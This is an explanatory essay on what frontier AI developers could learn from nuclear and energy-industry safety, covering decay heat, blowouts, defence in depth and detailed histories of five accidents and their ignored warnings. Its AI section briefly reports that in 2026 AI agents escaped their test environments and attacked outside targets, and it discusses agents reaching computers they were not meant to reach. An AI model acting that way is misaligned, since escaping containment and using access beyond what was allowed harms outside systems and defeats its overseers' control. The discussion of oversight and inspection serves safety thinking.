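# Lessons from nuclear and energy-industry safety for the development of advanced AI

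## The industries, their hazards and the comparison with AI

Civil nuclear power and the oil and gas industry must both control large amounts of energy and dangerous material, and both have a long record of serious accidents. The worst accidents changed how companies in each industry investigate failures, inspect one another's plants, calculate risk and answer to regulators. Some researchers, former employees and executives now want the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems to borrow these practices. The practices were developed in response to the particular hazards of reactors, wells and refineries, so judging the idea requires some knowledge of how those facilities fail.

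### Reactors and decay heat

A power reactor uses heat from nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei, to boil water. Its fuel is uranium, usually as ceramic pellets inside thin metal tubes. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus splits into two lighter ones and releases heat and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Water flows past the tubes and carries the heat away to make steam, which turns a generator. To stop the chain reaction, operators push control rods into the core, the part of the reactor that holds the fuel. The rods absorb neutrons, and fission nearly stops within seconds.

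A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because the lighter nuclei left behind by fission are radioactive and continue to break down, which control rods cannot stop. Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer who writes for the general public, describes removing this "decay heat" as the key factor in many accident scenarios. According to a US Department of Energy training handbook, reproduced in Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, the core still produces about 7% of its earlier power just after shutdown, so a reactor that was running at 1,000 megawatts (MW) still produces about 70 MW. The figure may fall to about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. It then declines much more slowly and stays significant for weeks or even months.

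One per cent of 1,000 MW of heat is 10 MW, enough to boil away roughly four litres of water every second, or more than 300 tonnes a day. A station that sends 1,000 MW of electricity to the grid makes about three times as much heat, so it needs about three times as much water. The water has to be supplied continuously, and at most existing plants this takes pumps that need electricity.

If the cooling fails for long enough, the water boils off, the tubes overheat and the fuel begins to melt. This is core damage, which reactor safety systems mainly exist to prevent. At high temperatures, the tubes' zirconium alloy also reacts with steam, producing hydrogen and more heat. Used fuel outside the reactor needs cooling too, as *Calculation Of Decay Heat*, from the same handbook, shows. A core can melt without harming anyone off-site if the building around it stays intact.

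### Blowouts and process safety

Oil and gas sit in porous rock under great pressure, which a drilling crew cannot switch off. While drilling, the crew keeps the hole full of drilling mud, a dense fluid whose weight pushes back against that pressure. The pressure at the bottom of the hole is the density of the mud times gravity times depth (P = ρgh). Mud of 1,200 kilograms per cubic metre in a well 3,000 metres deep therefore exerts a pressure of about 35 million pascals on the rock, about 350 times atmospheric pressure.

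If the fluid in the rock pushes harder than the mud in the well, it enters the well, which drillers call a kick. They can usually control a kick by closing valves at the top and pumping in heavier mud, though mud that is too heavy cracks the rock and drains into it. Gas is the worst case because it expands as it rises and pushes mud out ahead of it. This lightens the column of mud holding back the reservoir, so more gas comes in. If the crew fails to control a kick, the uncontrolled flow of oil or gas that follows is called a blowout. The last mechanical defence is the blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves on the wellhead that can close around the drill pipe or cut through it. On an offshore rig, engines and electrical equipment above the preventer can ignite the gas, and the crew can escape only by sea.

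Refineries heat crude oil, put it under pressure and separate it into fuels, so they hold a great deal of hot, flammable material. They also have everyday hazards such as ladders, wet floors and trucks. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) started from the difference between these dangers. The oil company BP formed the panel on the advice of a federal accident board after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. In the panel's terms, personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure, malfunctioning equipment and anything else that can lead to a fire, an explosion or a release of dangerous material. Those accidents can kill many workers at once, and people living nearby.

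Success at preventing personal injuries is poor evidence of success at process safety. BP had cut its injury rate considerably and took the improvement as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. The panel called this a mistake and found serious weaknesses in process safety culture at all five of BP's US refineries. The mistake is easy to make because minor injuries are frequent enough to count every month, while a refinery may go for decades without a major explosion even if its valves are poorly maintained.

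People in the nuclear field helped produce these findings and took an interest in them. Frank Bowman, a retired admiral on the panel, had run the US Navy's reactor programme, and the Department of Energy (2007) circulated the panel's recommendations as relevant to safe operations at its own facilities.

The accidents that come up most often in this history run from 1957 to 2011:

- Windscale, a reactor site in north-west England, October 1957
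- Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, 28 March 1979
- Chernobyl, a nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine, 26 April 1986
- Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, 6 July 1988
- Texas City, a refinery in Texas, 23 March 2005
- Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, 20 April 2010
- Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power station in Japan, 11 March 2011

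### Defence in depth

Designers of hazardous plants assume that any part may fail, so they provide backups. Defence in depth does this systematically, with several independent barriers arranged so that no single failure leads to disaster. Ferrier and Barbaud (2017), engineers at the French electricity company EDF, date its arrival in nuclear safety to the 1960s and early 1970s. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report by a group of experts who advise the agency's head, gives a fuller account.

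The Government of Uzbekistan's *NPP Safety* (2026), an explanation for the public, lists the physical barriers in a nuclear plant: the fuel pellet, which traps most of the radioactive products; the sealed metal tube; the steel pressure vessel; and the concrete containment building. The IAEA's experts pointed out that barriers alone cannot give enough assurance, because the barriers themselves need protection. They therefore also described five levels of defence, each of which takes effect if the one before it fails.

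A pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor core shows how the five levels of defence in depth work. Level one is to make the pipe well, with good steel and thickness to spare, and to maintain it. If a crack opens anyway, instruments detect the leak and operators shut the reactor down for repairs (level two). If the pipe bursts before they can act, separate emergency systems flood the core with water (level three). If those also fail, the staff use whatever equipment and fresh water they can find, and try above all to keep the containment building intact (level four). At level five, the authorities act outside the plant by measuring radiation, telling people to shelter or leave, and restricting food. Early versions of the scheme had only the first three levels. Engineers extended it as they studied severe accidents, including Three Mile Island, and the IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in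 Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses all five.

The protection gained from using several safeguards depends almost entirely on their being independent. If three safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together one time in a million. But if a single flood would disable all three, the chance of losing them is at least the chance of that flood. This is called a common-cause failure. The IAEA's experts gave fire, flooding and earthquakes as examples, since any of these can start an accident and also disable the equipment for dealing with it. Their remedies were to keep duplicate systems physically apart and to build some of them to different designs, so that one manufacturing fault cannot disable them all.

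They also insisted that a plant that has lost one layer of defence must not keep operating merely because the others remain, and that plans for managing an accident do not make up for bad design in the earlier layers. They conceded that independent layers may not be feasible for a few events, such as the sudden failure of the pressure vessel. The only recourse in those cases is extra care with materials, inspection and safety margins.

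Ferrier and Barbaud of EDF, which runs France's reactors, hold that the Fukushima accidents confirmed the merits of defence in depth. That is a generous reading, given that three cores melted and their employer has a stake in the concept. It is easier to accept the narrower claim that regulators and operators wanted more defence in depth after Fukushima, and that nobody proposed to do without it.

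### What a frontier developer does

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company that trains and runs the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Training means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model, called weights, until it predicts text well, and then adjusting them further by rewarding good performance on tasks such as writing software. Before releasing a model, the company tests it, and its staff often use it for their own coding and research. Most frontier developers then sell access to the model while keeping it on computers they control, but some companies publish the weights for anyone to download.

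Much of the present concern is about agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out long tasks without a person approving every step. Even before release, an agent can do damage if it reaches computers it was not supposed to reach, either during a test or while working inside the company. Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026) gives examples of the accidents people fear: an electricity grid or a city's water supply shuts down, or a health system misdiagnoses patients on a large scale. Others fear a permanent loss of control over systems more capable than their makers, with human extinction as the extreme case. Bhardwaj wrote of large-scale harm as something still to come, so the comparison is between an industry that has already had several disasters and one whose worst accidents are so far only predicted.

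The distinction between personal safety and process safety applies fairly naturally to AI. A developer can measure and reduce how often its chatbot gives rude or false answers without learning much about whether an agent could break out of its test environment. Treating progress on the first as evidence about the second would repeat BP's mistake of taking falling injury rates as a sign of good process safety.

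The comparison with nuclear power is older than 2026, but events that year made it urgent. Over the summer, companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped their controlled environments and attacked outside targets. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's main safety framework before leaving the company, responded with an essay in *The Atlantic*. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he argued that AI laboratories need redundant safeguards like those in aviation or nuclear power (defence in depth), so that an occasional and inevitable human error does not lead to disaster.

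Company heads were asking for oversight too. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who would work within AI companies for extended periods. In the Los Angeles Times that month, David Victor, a professor of public policy, compared the idea with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which US reactor operators have inspected one another since 1979. He thought Amodei's version lacked the necessary independence. Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, admires the institute but was less hopeful about AI. He thought that probably none of the escapes so far was enough to bring about serious self-regulation. At the end of September, AI executives committed at a White House meeting to regulate themselves through internal controls and outside analysts. The president opposes government rules for the industry.

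### Weapons and power plants

When people compare AI with nuclear technology, they often mean nuclear weapons. In that comparison, AI is a source of military power, the danger comes from states or terrorists who would deliberately use it to do harm, and the remedies are treaties, export controls and deterrence. The comparison with nuclear power plants concerns a company that is legally allowed to run its machine and does not want it to hurt anyone. The remedies in that case are inspection, investigation, engineering margins and a regulator. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) also separates domestic safety regulation from strategy and treaties.

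Mixing the two up leads to bad arguments, because an objection to one may not apply to the other. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that AI and nuclear weapons differ more than they resemble each other. A country can run power reactors without the enrichment and reprocessing that a bomb requires, so inspectors can watch for those activities, but there is no similar boundary between a helpful AI model and a harmful one. Reactors and centrifuges are hard to move across a border unnoticed, while anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it openly. Firms built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. These differences are good reasons to doubt that states could stop AI from spreading, but they matter much less to whether a company can keep its own agents inside a test environment. The dominance of private firms even makes AI more like the American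 nuclear power industry, where private companies run most of the reactors.

Nuclear specialists distinguish between safety, security and safeguards. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, a paper about the use of AI in nuclear facilities, define safety as preventing accidents and unintentional releases of radiation, security as guarding against theft and deliberate releases, and safeguards as keeping nuclear material out of weapons. The comparison of AI with nuclear power plants is about safety, and the comparison with nuclear weapons is largely about safeguards. Security matters to both, because a thief who copies a model's weights bypasses both the owner's precautions and any export controls.

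Some of the confusion arises because the IAEA both checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons and publishes guidance on reactor safety, so "an IAEA for AI" could mean a body that does either job. Klyman and Piliero recount that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an equivalent body to promote the safe use of AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that regulates US nuclear plants. The choice of model makes a large practical difference to safety because the IAEA advises governments on how to run reactors safely but leaves the responsibility with them, whereas the commission can refuse a plant its licence.

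## How five energy accidents happened

Before each of the five accidents, somebody in the industry had seen the danger and reported it, but the people who could have acted did nothing or too little. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) think this is typical of industrial disasters. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from such disasters, they argue that the hazards were well known and went unaddressed for social, political and economic reasons, though people tend to regard the disasters as freak events. The five histories largely support this view, but the warnings differed in how clear they were and how widely they circulated.

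### Three Mile Island, 1979

The second reactor at Three Mile Island kept its cooling water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure so that it stayed liquid at high temperature. In two steam generators, this water heated a separate loop of water, the feedwater, which boiled into steam that drove the turbine. A tank containing water and steam, called the pressuriser, maintained the pressure in the cooling water. It had a relief valve at the top that opened if the pressure rose too high, and a block valve that operators could close if the relief valve stuck open.

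The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, reconstructed the accident from plant records and sworn testimony. The feedwater pumps stopped 36 seconds after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, while the reactor was at 97% power. A crew had been clearing a clogged pipe, and water had probably leaked into the compressed-air lines that worked nearby valves, as had happened at least twice before. The turbine shut down within two seconds. Without feedwater to carry away its heat, the reactor's water expanded, and the relief valve opened as intended. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped. Fission nearly stopped, leaving decay heat at about 6% of full power.

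Five seconds later the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. Nothing on the control panel directly showed the valve's position. A light showed only that the electrical signal to the valve had changed, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes about 120,000 litres of water, more than a third of what the cooling system could hold, escaped through the valve and through a line that the operators were using to drain water.

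Emergency pumps started automatically two minutes into the accident and forced in about 3,800 litres of water a minute. If the operators had left them alone, the core would have stayed undamaged even with the valve open. About two and a half minutes later, an operator switched one pump off and cut the flow from the other to less than 380 litres a minute.

He did this because the water level in the pressuriser was rising. Operators used that level to judge how much water the whole system held, which worked well enough when there was no leak. With a hole at the top of the pressuriser, the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water out of the core and up into the pressuriser. The level therefore rose while the core was losing water. Their training had taught the operators never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without its cushion of steam they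 would have trouble controlling the pressure and might damage the pipes. A rising level with falling pressure was a sign of this kind of leak, but nobody had programmed the training simulator to reproduce that combination.

The crew had other clues that the relief valve was open. The pipe leading from it reached about 140°C, and one emergency procedure listed 93°C as a sign of an open valve. But a valve there had been leaking slightly for some time, and the crew had grown used to readings around 93°C. More than 100 alarms also went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the commission.

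Shortly after five o'clock, the main pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators switched them off to protect them, the last two at 5:41, which stopped the forced flow of water through the core. The staff closed the block valve at 6:22 but did not resume emergency injection for almost another hour. By then, as much as two thirds of the core had been above the water. Years later, engineers who got inside the reactor found that about half of the core had melted.

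The containment building held nearly all the radioactive material. The commission estimated that the most exposed person outside the plant received 70 millirems, less than people there receive from natural sources in a year. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the commission, thought this vindicated defence in depth, and argued in a separate statement that the building would have held even if the whole core had melted. The full commission thought that highly probable but not certain, partly because its calculations left out further mistakes by the operators and depended on the rock under this particular plant.

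Much of this sequence had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In September 1977, a relief valve there stuck open, the pressuriser level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency cooling. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was at only 9% power, and the incident had no serious consequences.

Babcock & Wilcox had supplied the reactors at both plants. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at the company wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly, perhaps probably, have uncovered the core. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had pointed to the same danger in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity company, analysed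 why water level and pressure would move in opposite directions. His work reached the manufacturer and the regulator, but neither told the plants. Relief valves had by then stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and the company had not told its customers about those failures either.

Kemeny's commission blamed a lack of "closure". People raised safety questions and sometimes studied them, but nobody was responsible for resolving them and telling the operators. The commission also found that regulators and designers had concentrated on the sudden rupture of the largest cooling pipe. That emergency happens too fast for people to influence, so they worked on automatic equipment and assumed that a plant able to survive a huge leak could survive a small one. But a small leak develops slowly enough for operators to make it worse. Pigford objected to his fellow commissioners' emphasis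 on attitudes, which they had not examined directly, but he agreed that the industry had no effective way to learn from its own plants.

### Chernobyl, 1986

The reactor at Chernobyl's unit 4 exploded during a test of safety equipment. When a nuclear plant loses outside electricity, its pumps need another source of power until the diesel generators start. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after its steam supply had stopped could power the pumps during that time.

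Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet design that uses graphite to slow neutrons, because slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235. Water runs through the core in about 1,600 tubes to carry away heat, and it also absorbs some neutrons. When more of the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so the chain reaction speeds up and the extra heat boils more water. Engineers call steam bubbles voids, and they call this feedback a positive void coefficient. In most other power reactors the water itself slows the neutrons, so boiling weakens the chain reaction.

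The void coefficient is the change in reactivity for each percentage-point increase in the share of the coolant that is steam. Reactivity measures how strongly the chain reaction tends to grow. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) gives the RBMK's coefficient as about −1.3 × 10⁻⁴ with fresh fuel and between +2.0 × 10⁻⁴ and +2.5 × 10⁻⁴ with the partly used fuel of normal operation. At the top of that range, replacing all the water with steam adds 100 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.025 of reactivity.

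That number should be compared with β, the fraction of neutrons that come out seconds after fission instead of immediately, which is about 0.005 in such fuel. This delay makes a reactor slow enough to control. If reactivity exceeds β, the chain reaction can grow on the immediate neutrons alone, and power can multiply within a second. Losing all the water could therefore add about five times the reactivity needed for a runaway. The design documents nevertheless gave the void coefficient as negative in normal operation.

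The control rods had a fault too. The designers hung a length of graphite beneath the absorbing part of most rods to keep neutron-absorbing water from filling the space when a rod was raised. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out first. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency shutdown could briefly increase the power in the bottom of the core. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

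Both problems got worse when operators had raised too many rods. Plant rules limited this with a reactivity margin, the number of standard rods' worth of absorption still in the core. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, staff needed the chief engineer's permission to continue below 26 rods and had to shut the reactor down below 15, and they understood these limits as meant to keep power evenly spread across a very large core. The instruments for determining the margin were about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

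On the afternoon of 25 April 1986 the staff disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test procedure allowed. The reactor then ran at half power for about 11 hours, which nobody had planned. The IAEA group did not think the disconnection affected the outcome, but saw running for so long without the system as a sign that the plant lacked a safety culture. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core. At 00:28 on 26 April, during a switch between control systems, power fell to 30 MW of heat, about 1% of normal. The operators raised more control rods to restore it, but settled for about 200 MW, although the test plan called for at least 700 MW. No rule at the time forbade running at such low power, contrary to what Soviet experts first said. By 01:00 the reactivity margin was below the equivalent of 15 control rods, and the operators probably did not know.

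All eight main pumps were running, sending a great deal of water through the core that was already close to boiling. At 01:23:04 the operators cut off the turbine's steam. The four pumps it powered began to slow, and more water boiled. At 01:23:40, on the foreman's instructions, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The power alarms went off three seconds later. Fuel channels burst. The enclosure around the core could withstand only two burst channels at once, and the steam lifted the 2,000-tonne plate covering the core, breaking the remaining channels as it rose. Two workers died that night, and 28 people died of acute radiation sickness in the following months.

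Specialists have disagreed about what started the runaway. Nuclear Engineering International describes one view that the slowing pumps and slightly warmer water were enough to start boiling at the bottom of the core, and another that the rods caused it. The IAEA group thought the shutdown "may well have been the decisive contributory factor". The group also questioned whether the cause mattered, since a failed pump or a broken fuel channel could have led to almost the same accident in that reactor.

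Soviet engineers had seen both weaknesses before. In 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, at Leningrad, wrecked a fuel channel, and the authorities responded by setting the 26-rod and 15-rod limits. The operators at Chernobyl knew the limits but did not know that breaking them would make the reactor far more prone to a runaway.

Physicists identified the rod problem in 1983 while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. A letter from the time, which the website Forgotten Chernobyl publishes in an unofficial translation, reports an initial rise of 0.03β when 24 emergency rods went down together, and a slightly smaller effect in earlier tests at Chernobyl's own units 3 and 4. The size of the effect depends on how power is distributed through the core, and on the night of the accident the top and bottom halves were behaving almost like two separate reactors. The earlier figures had looked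 harmless because, even for 200 rods, simple proportion gives only about 0.25β.

The RBMK's chief designer told the other plants about the discovery and said he would change the design. He did not change it, and nobody imposed the limits on raising rods that his organisation had announced. The IAEA group attributed this to a widespread belief that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise. It also found poor communication between designers, operators and regulators, and noted that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island.

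### Piper Alpha, 1988

The Piper Alpha platform produced oil and gas for the American company Occidental and was also a junction for gas pipelines from nearby platforms. Like most such platforms, it controlled maintenance through permits to work. Each permit is a form that authorises one job, records which equipment is out of use and requires a signature before anyone restarts it. The system protects people only if each shift tells the next which jobs are unfinished.

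On 6 July 1988, one of the two pumps that handled condensate, a flammable liquid separated from the gas, was out of service for maintenance. Under a separate permit, contractors had also removed a safety valve from the pump's pipework for testing and covered the opening with a metal plate. They had not finished by evening. The night shift knew about the work on the pump but not about the missing valve, whose location could not be seen from the pump.

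The other pump stopped at about 9:45 pm and would not restart. The pump under maintenance was still intact, so the operators put it back into service, and condensate leaked around the plate. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, considered this the most likely explanation. The leak exploded at about 10 pm. The internal walls could resist a fire but not a blast, and burning oil soon spread. Staff had switched the platform's fire pumps to manual to avoid sucking in divers working in the water, and nobody could reach the controls to start them.

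Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, shared Piper Alpha's oil pipeline to shore. Their managers knew that Piper Alpha was on fire but were slow to stop production on their own authority, and their continued pumping kept up the pressure that drove oil back towards the fire. Some 20 minutes after the first explosion, the heat burst the gas pipeline from Tartan, and a far larger fire engulfed Piper Alpha. Stopping production immediately would have deprived the early fire of fuel, though the long gas pipelines would still have been full of high-pressure gas. Many of the men had gathered in the accommodation block to wait for helicopters, which could not land in the smoke. The disaster killed 167 people, including two rescuers, and 61 of those on board survived.

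Ten months earlier, in September 1987, a worker had died on the same platform in an accident that exposed faults in the permits and in the handover between shifts. Occidental pleaded guilty to a safety offence over his death. Its managers therefore had to examine the system, but they had not fixed it by the following summer, when it failed. Cullen thought they were too easily satisfied that it was working, because they heard of no problems and assumed there were none. A government inspector who visited in June 1988 also missed the faults.

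### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

BP, the owner of the Texas City refinery, had hired the rig Deepwater Horizon to drill the Macondo well off Louisiana. Transocean owned the rig and employed most of its crew, and another contractor, Halliburton, supplied the cement. By 20 April 2010 the drilling was over, and the crew was preparing to seal the well so that another rig could return to it later. The cement at the bottom would then have to hold back the oil and gas in place of the weight of the drilling mud.

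Engineers check the cement with a negative-pressure test. They replace part of the mud with seawater, which is lighter, so that the pressure in the well falls below the pressure in the surrounding rock. At Macondo the seawater reached about 2,500 metres below the surface. If the mud weighed 1,700 kilograms per cubic metre and seawater weighs 1,030, the pressure fell by roughly 16 million pascals (from P = ρgh), or 160 times atmospheric pressure. The crew then opens the drill pipe until its pressure falls to zero and closes it again. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows, but if fluid is entering the well, the pressure rises.

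The crew released the pressure several times, but it kept returning, the last time to about 1,400 pounds per square inch, nearly 100 times atmospheric pressure. They then watched a narrower pipe, the kill line, which should have given the same reading because it connected to the same part of the well. It showed no flow for half an hour. A likely reason is that thick fluid had blocked it. One of the crew attributed the pressure in the drill pipe to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud higher up presses on a rubber seal and squeezes the fluid below. The two BP supervisors on the rig accepted this explanation, although investigators later found no physical basis for it. There were no government rules or industry standards for interpreting the test. At about eight in the evening, the supervisors declared it a success.

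The crew kept replacing mud with seawater, and within an hour oil and gas were entering the well. Nobody recognised the signs in the pressure readings until mud came up onto the rig at about 9:40. By then gas had passed the blowout preventer on the seabed. The gas exploded about ten minutes later and killed 11 people. The preventer failed to seal the well, which flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

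Four months earlier, in December 2009, another Transocean crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on a rig working for Shell in the British North Sea. They too had tested the well, believed it was sealed, begun replacing mud with seawater and failed to notice oil and gas coming in. Mud burst onto the rig before they managed to shut the well. Transocean prepared a presentation about the incident and, days before the Macondo disaster, sent an advisory to rigs in its North Sea fleet. According to the presidential commission on the spill, neither reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew. Transocean maintained that the two events differed because the North Sea crew had relied on a mechanical valve and their well had passed its test, but the commission thought the basic facts were the same. The Deepwater Horizon's crew had also had a warning at Macondo itself on 8 March, when fluid entered the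 well for about half an hour before anybody noticed.

### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut outside power to Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The three operating reactors shut down automatically, and the diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami some 14 metres high hit the plant, where the ground around the first four reactors was 10 metres above sea level. The water wrecked the seawater pumps on the shore and flooded the low-lying rooms that held most of the generators, switchboards and batteries. The plant had spare equipment, but a single flood could reach nearly all of it. Three cores melted over the next few days, and hydrogen explosions tore open three of the reactor buildings.

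TEPCO originally designed the plant for a wave of 3.1 metres, the height recorded at a nearby port after the 1960 Chile earthquake. By 2011 its official figure was 6.1 metres. In 2002 a government panel had concluded that a large tsunami could originate anywhere along the deep-sea trench off that coast, including stretches with no record of one. TEPCO's engineers applied this assumption to the plant in 2008 and calculated that water could reach 15.7 metres.

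TEPCO's senior managers doubted the assumption and were unsure how often such a wave would come, so they asked a civil engineering society to study the question and built nothing in the meantime. The regulator did not receive the new figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), an American expert review, quotes TEPCO's later admission that its nuclear managers had been "stuck on probability of risk" and lacked the will to improve protection even step by step.

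TEPCO had little outside pressure to do more. Officials, regulators and the industry had long assured the Japanese public that nuclear power was completely safe. According to the National Research Council, this "safety myth" stifled honest discussion of risk. The regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it depended on the industry's engineers for expertise. It also failed to pass on American requirements for coping with events worse than a plant is designed to withstand. TEPCO did not find out about these requirements on its own, even after they became public.

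Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the Japanese parliament's inquiry, called the accident man-made and said that it "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". It is easier to show that the accident could have been foreseen than that it could have been prevented. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court rejected residents' claims against the state, reasoning that a sea wall built for the 2008 estimate would probably have failed because the real tsunami was larger and came from a different direction. A dissenting judge replied that the company could also have made its buildings watertight. His point is strong, because the cores melted for lack of electricity and cooling, and some generators and switchboards could have been protected without keeping the whole site dry.

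Tohoku Electric's plant at Onagawa was nearer the epicentre and faced a wave of about 13 metres, but it stood 14.8 metres above the sea. When it was planned, the expected wave was only about 3 metres. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president, had pressed for high ground because he took ancient records of a great tsunami seriously. At Fukushima, TEPCO had instead cut a cliff of more than 30 metres down to 10, which made it easier to land heavy equipment and pump seawater. All three reactors at Onagawa shut down safely. Hirai's caution was essential, but the plant also had some luck. The earthquake had lowered the ground there by about a metre, so the wave came within a metre of the top.

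### How clear the warnings were

Hindsight makes a warning look clearer than it did at the time. An American nuclear plant can log more than 100 problems a day that need some correction, as the National Research Council points out, and most of them matter little. Histories of accidents include the report that turned out to be important but omit the others, as well as the plants where somebody heeded a warning and no accident followed. Five disasters therefore cannot show how often organisations ignore warnings, or how often doing so leads to disaster.

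This objection is weakest for Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, where people who understood the equipment had described the exact fault and had simple measures available, namely an instruction to keep the pumps running at Three Mile Island and a limit on raising the rods at Chernobyl. At Piper Alpha, the earlier death had exposed a weakness in the permit system, but it hadn't pointed to the particular pump or valve involved in the disaster. The objection is stronger for the Deepwater Horizon, whose owner had only four months to circulate a lesson from another ocean, and for Fukushima, where the calculation given to managers rested on a disputed assumption. But a crew that has just heard about a well flowing after a successful test is less likely to explain away a bad test result, and TEPCO could have moved a generator uphill without settling the dispute over the tsunami.

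| Accident | Technical trigger | Prior warning | Years of notice | Organisational reason for inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Relief valve stuck open; operators cut back the emergency cooling | Same valve failure and same mistake at Davis-Besse, September 1977; engineers' written warnings | 1.5 | Nobody had the job of turning warnings into instructions; experts concentrated on large pipe breaks |
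| Chernobyl, 1986 | Low-power test with too few rods in the core; positive void coefficient and graphite rod tips | Leningrad accident, 1975; rod effect found at Ignalina, 1983 | About 10 (Leningrad); 2 to 3 (Ignalina) | Designers did not explain the danger to operators and thought the conditions would never arise |
| Piper Alpha, 1988 | Restart of a pump whose safety valve was missing | Death on the same platform, September 1987, involving permits and handover | 0.8 | Managers took the absence of complaints as proof that permits worked |
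| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Failed cement seal; crew misread the negative-pressure test | Near-blowout on another Transocean rig, December 2009 | 0.3 | Transocean sent the lesson only to North Sea rigs |
| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | Tsunami flooded generators, switchboards and batteries | TEPCO's internal estimate of 15.7 metres, 2008 | About 3 | Managers asked for more study; the regulator was weak and tied to the industry |

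## Investigating accidents and reporting near misses

An organisation learns from an event only if someone notices it, reports it, works out its causes and tells the people who run similar equipment, and those people then change something. At Davis-Besse in 1977, the operators noticed the stuck valve and engineers at several organisations understood what it meant, but nobody told the operators at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse event was a near miss, or precursor, which does little or no harm but contains part of the sequence that leads to a major accident. Near misses happen far more often than disasters and leave the equipment intact and the witnesses unharmed, so organisations can learn from them with little loss. They are also easy to ignore, because nobody outside the plant demands an explanation.

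### What inquiries are able to find

The explanation that emerges after a disaster depends heavily on the investigators' powers. President Carter set up the Kemeny Commission two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident and gave it six months. He asked its 12 members to examine the accident's technical causes, the plant's owner, the emergency response, the information given to the public, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own licensing and inspection. Congress gave them the power to demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The members included a state governor, a trade union president, a nuclear engineer and a woman who lived near the plant. Their staff took more than 150 depositions (sworn interviews) and spoke to many more people informally.

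Without those powers, the commission could hardly have traced the lost warnings through the manufacturer's internal memos or questioned the people who sent and received them. Its mandate covered the regulator, so it could criticise the regulator's work, but it could only recommend changes. It recommended replacing the regulator's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter instead kept the five and gave the chairman more power.

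The first international account of Chernobyl was based on much weaker evidence. In August 1986 a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov described the accident at a week-long IAEA meeting in Vienna. The agency's expert group wrote its report, INSAG-1, largely from what the delegation had told it. The group could not demand documents or summon the reactor's designers. INSAG-1 mentioned weaknesses in the design but mostly blamed operators for breaking the rules.

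In 1991 a Soviet commission under Nikolai Steinberg, an engineer who had worked at Chernobyl, re-examined the design documents and operating rules. Its findings led the IAEA's experts to revise their account of the accident in their 1992 report, INSAG-7. Some of the supposed violations, such as running all eight main pumps at once, had not broken any rule. INSAG-7 gave much more weight to the control rods, the void coefficient and the institutions that had known about both, though it still criticised the way the operators ran the test.

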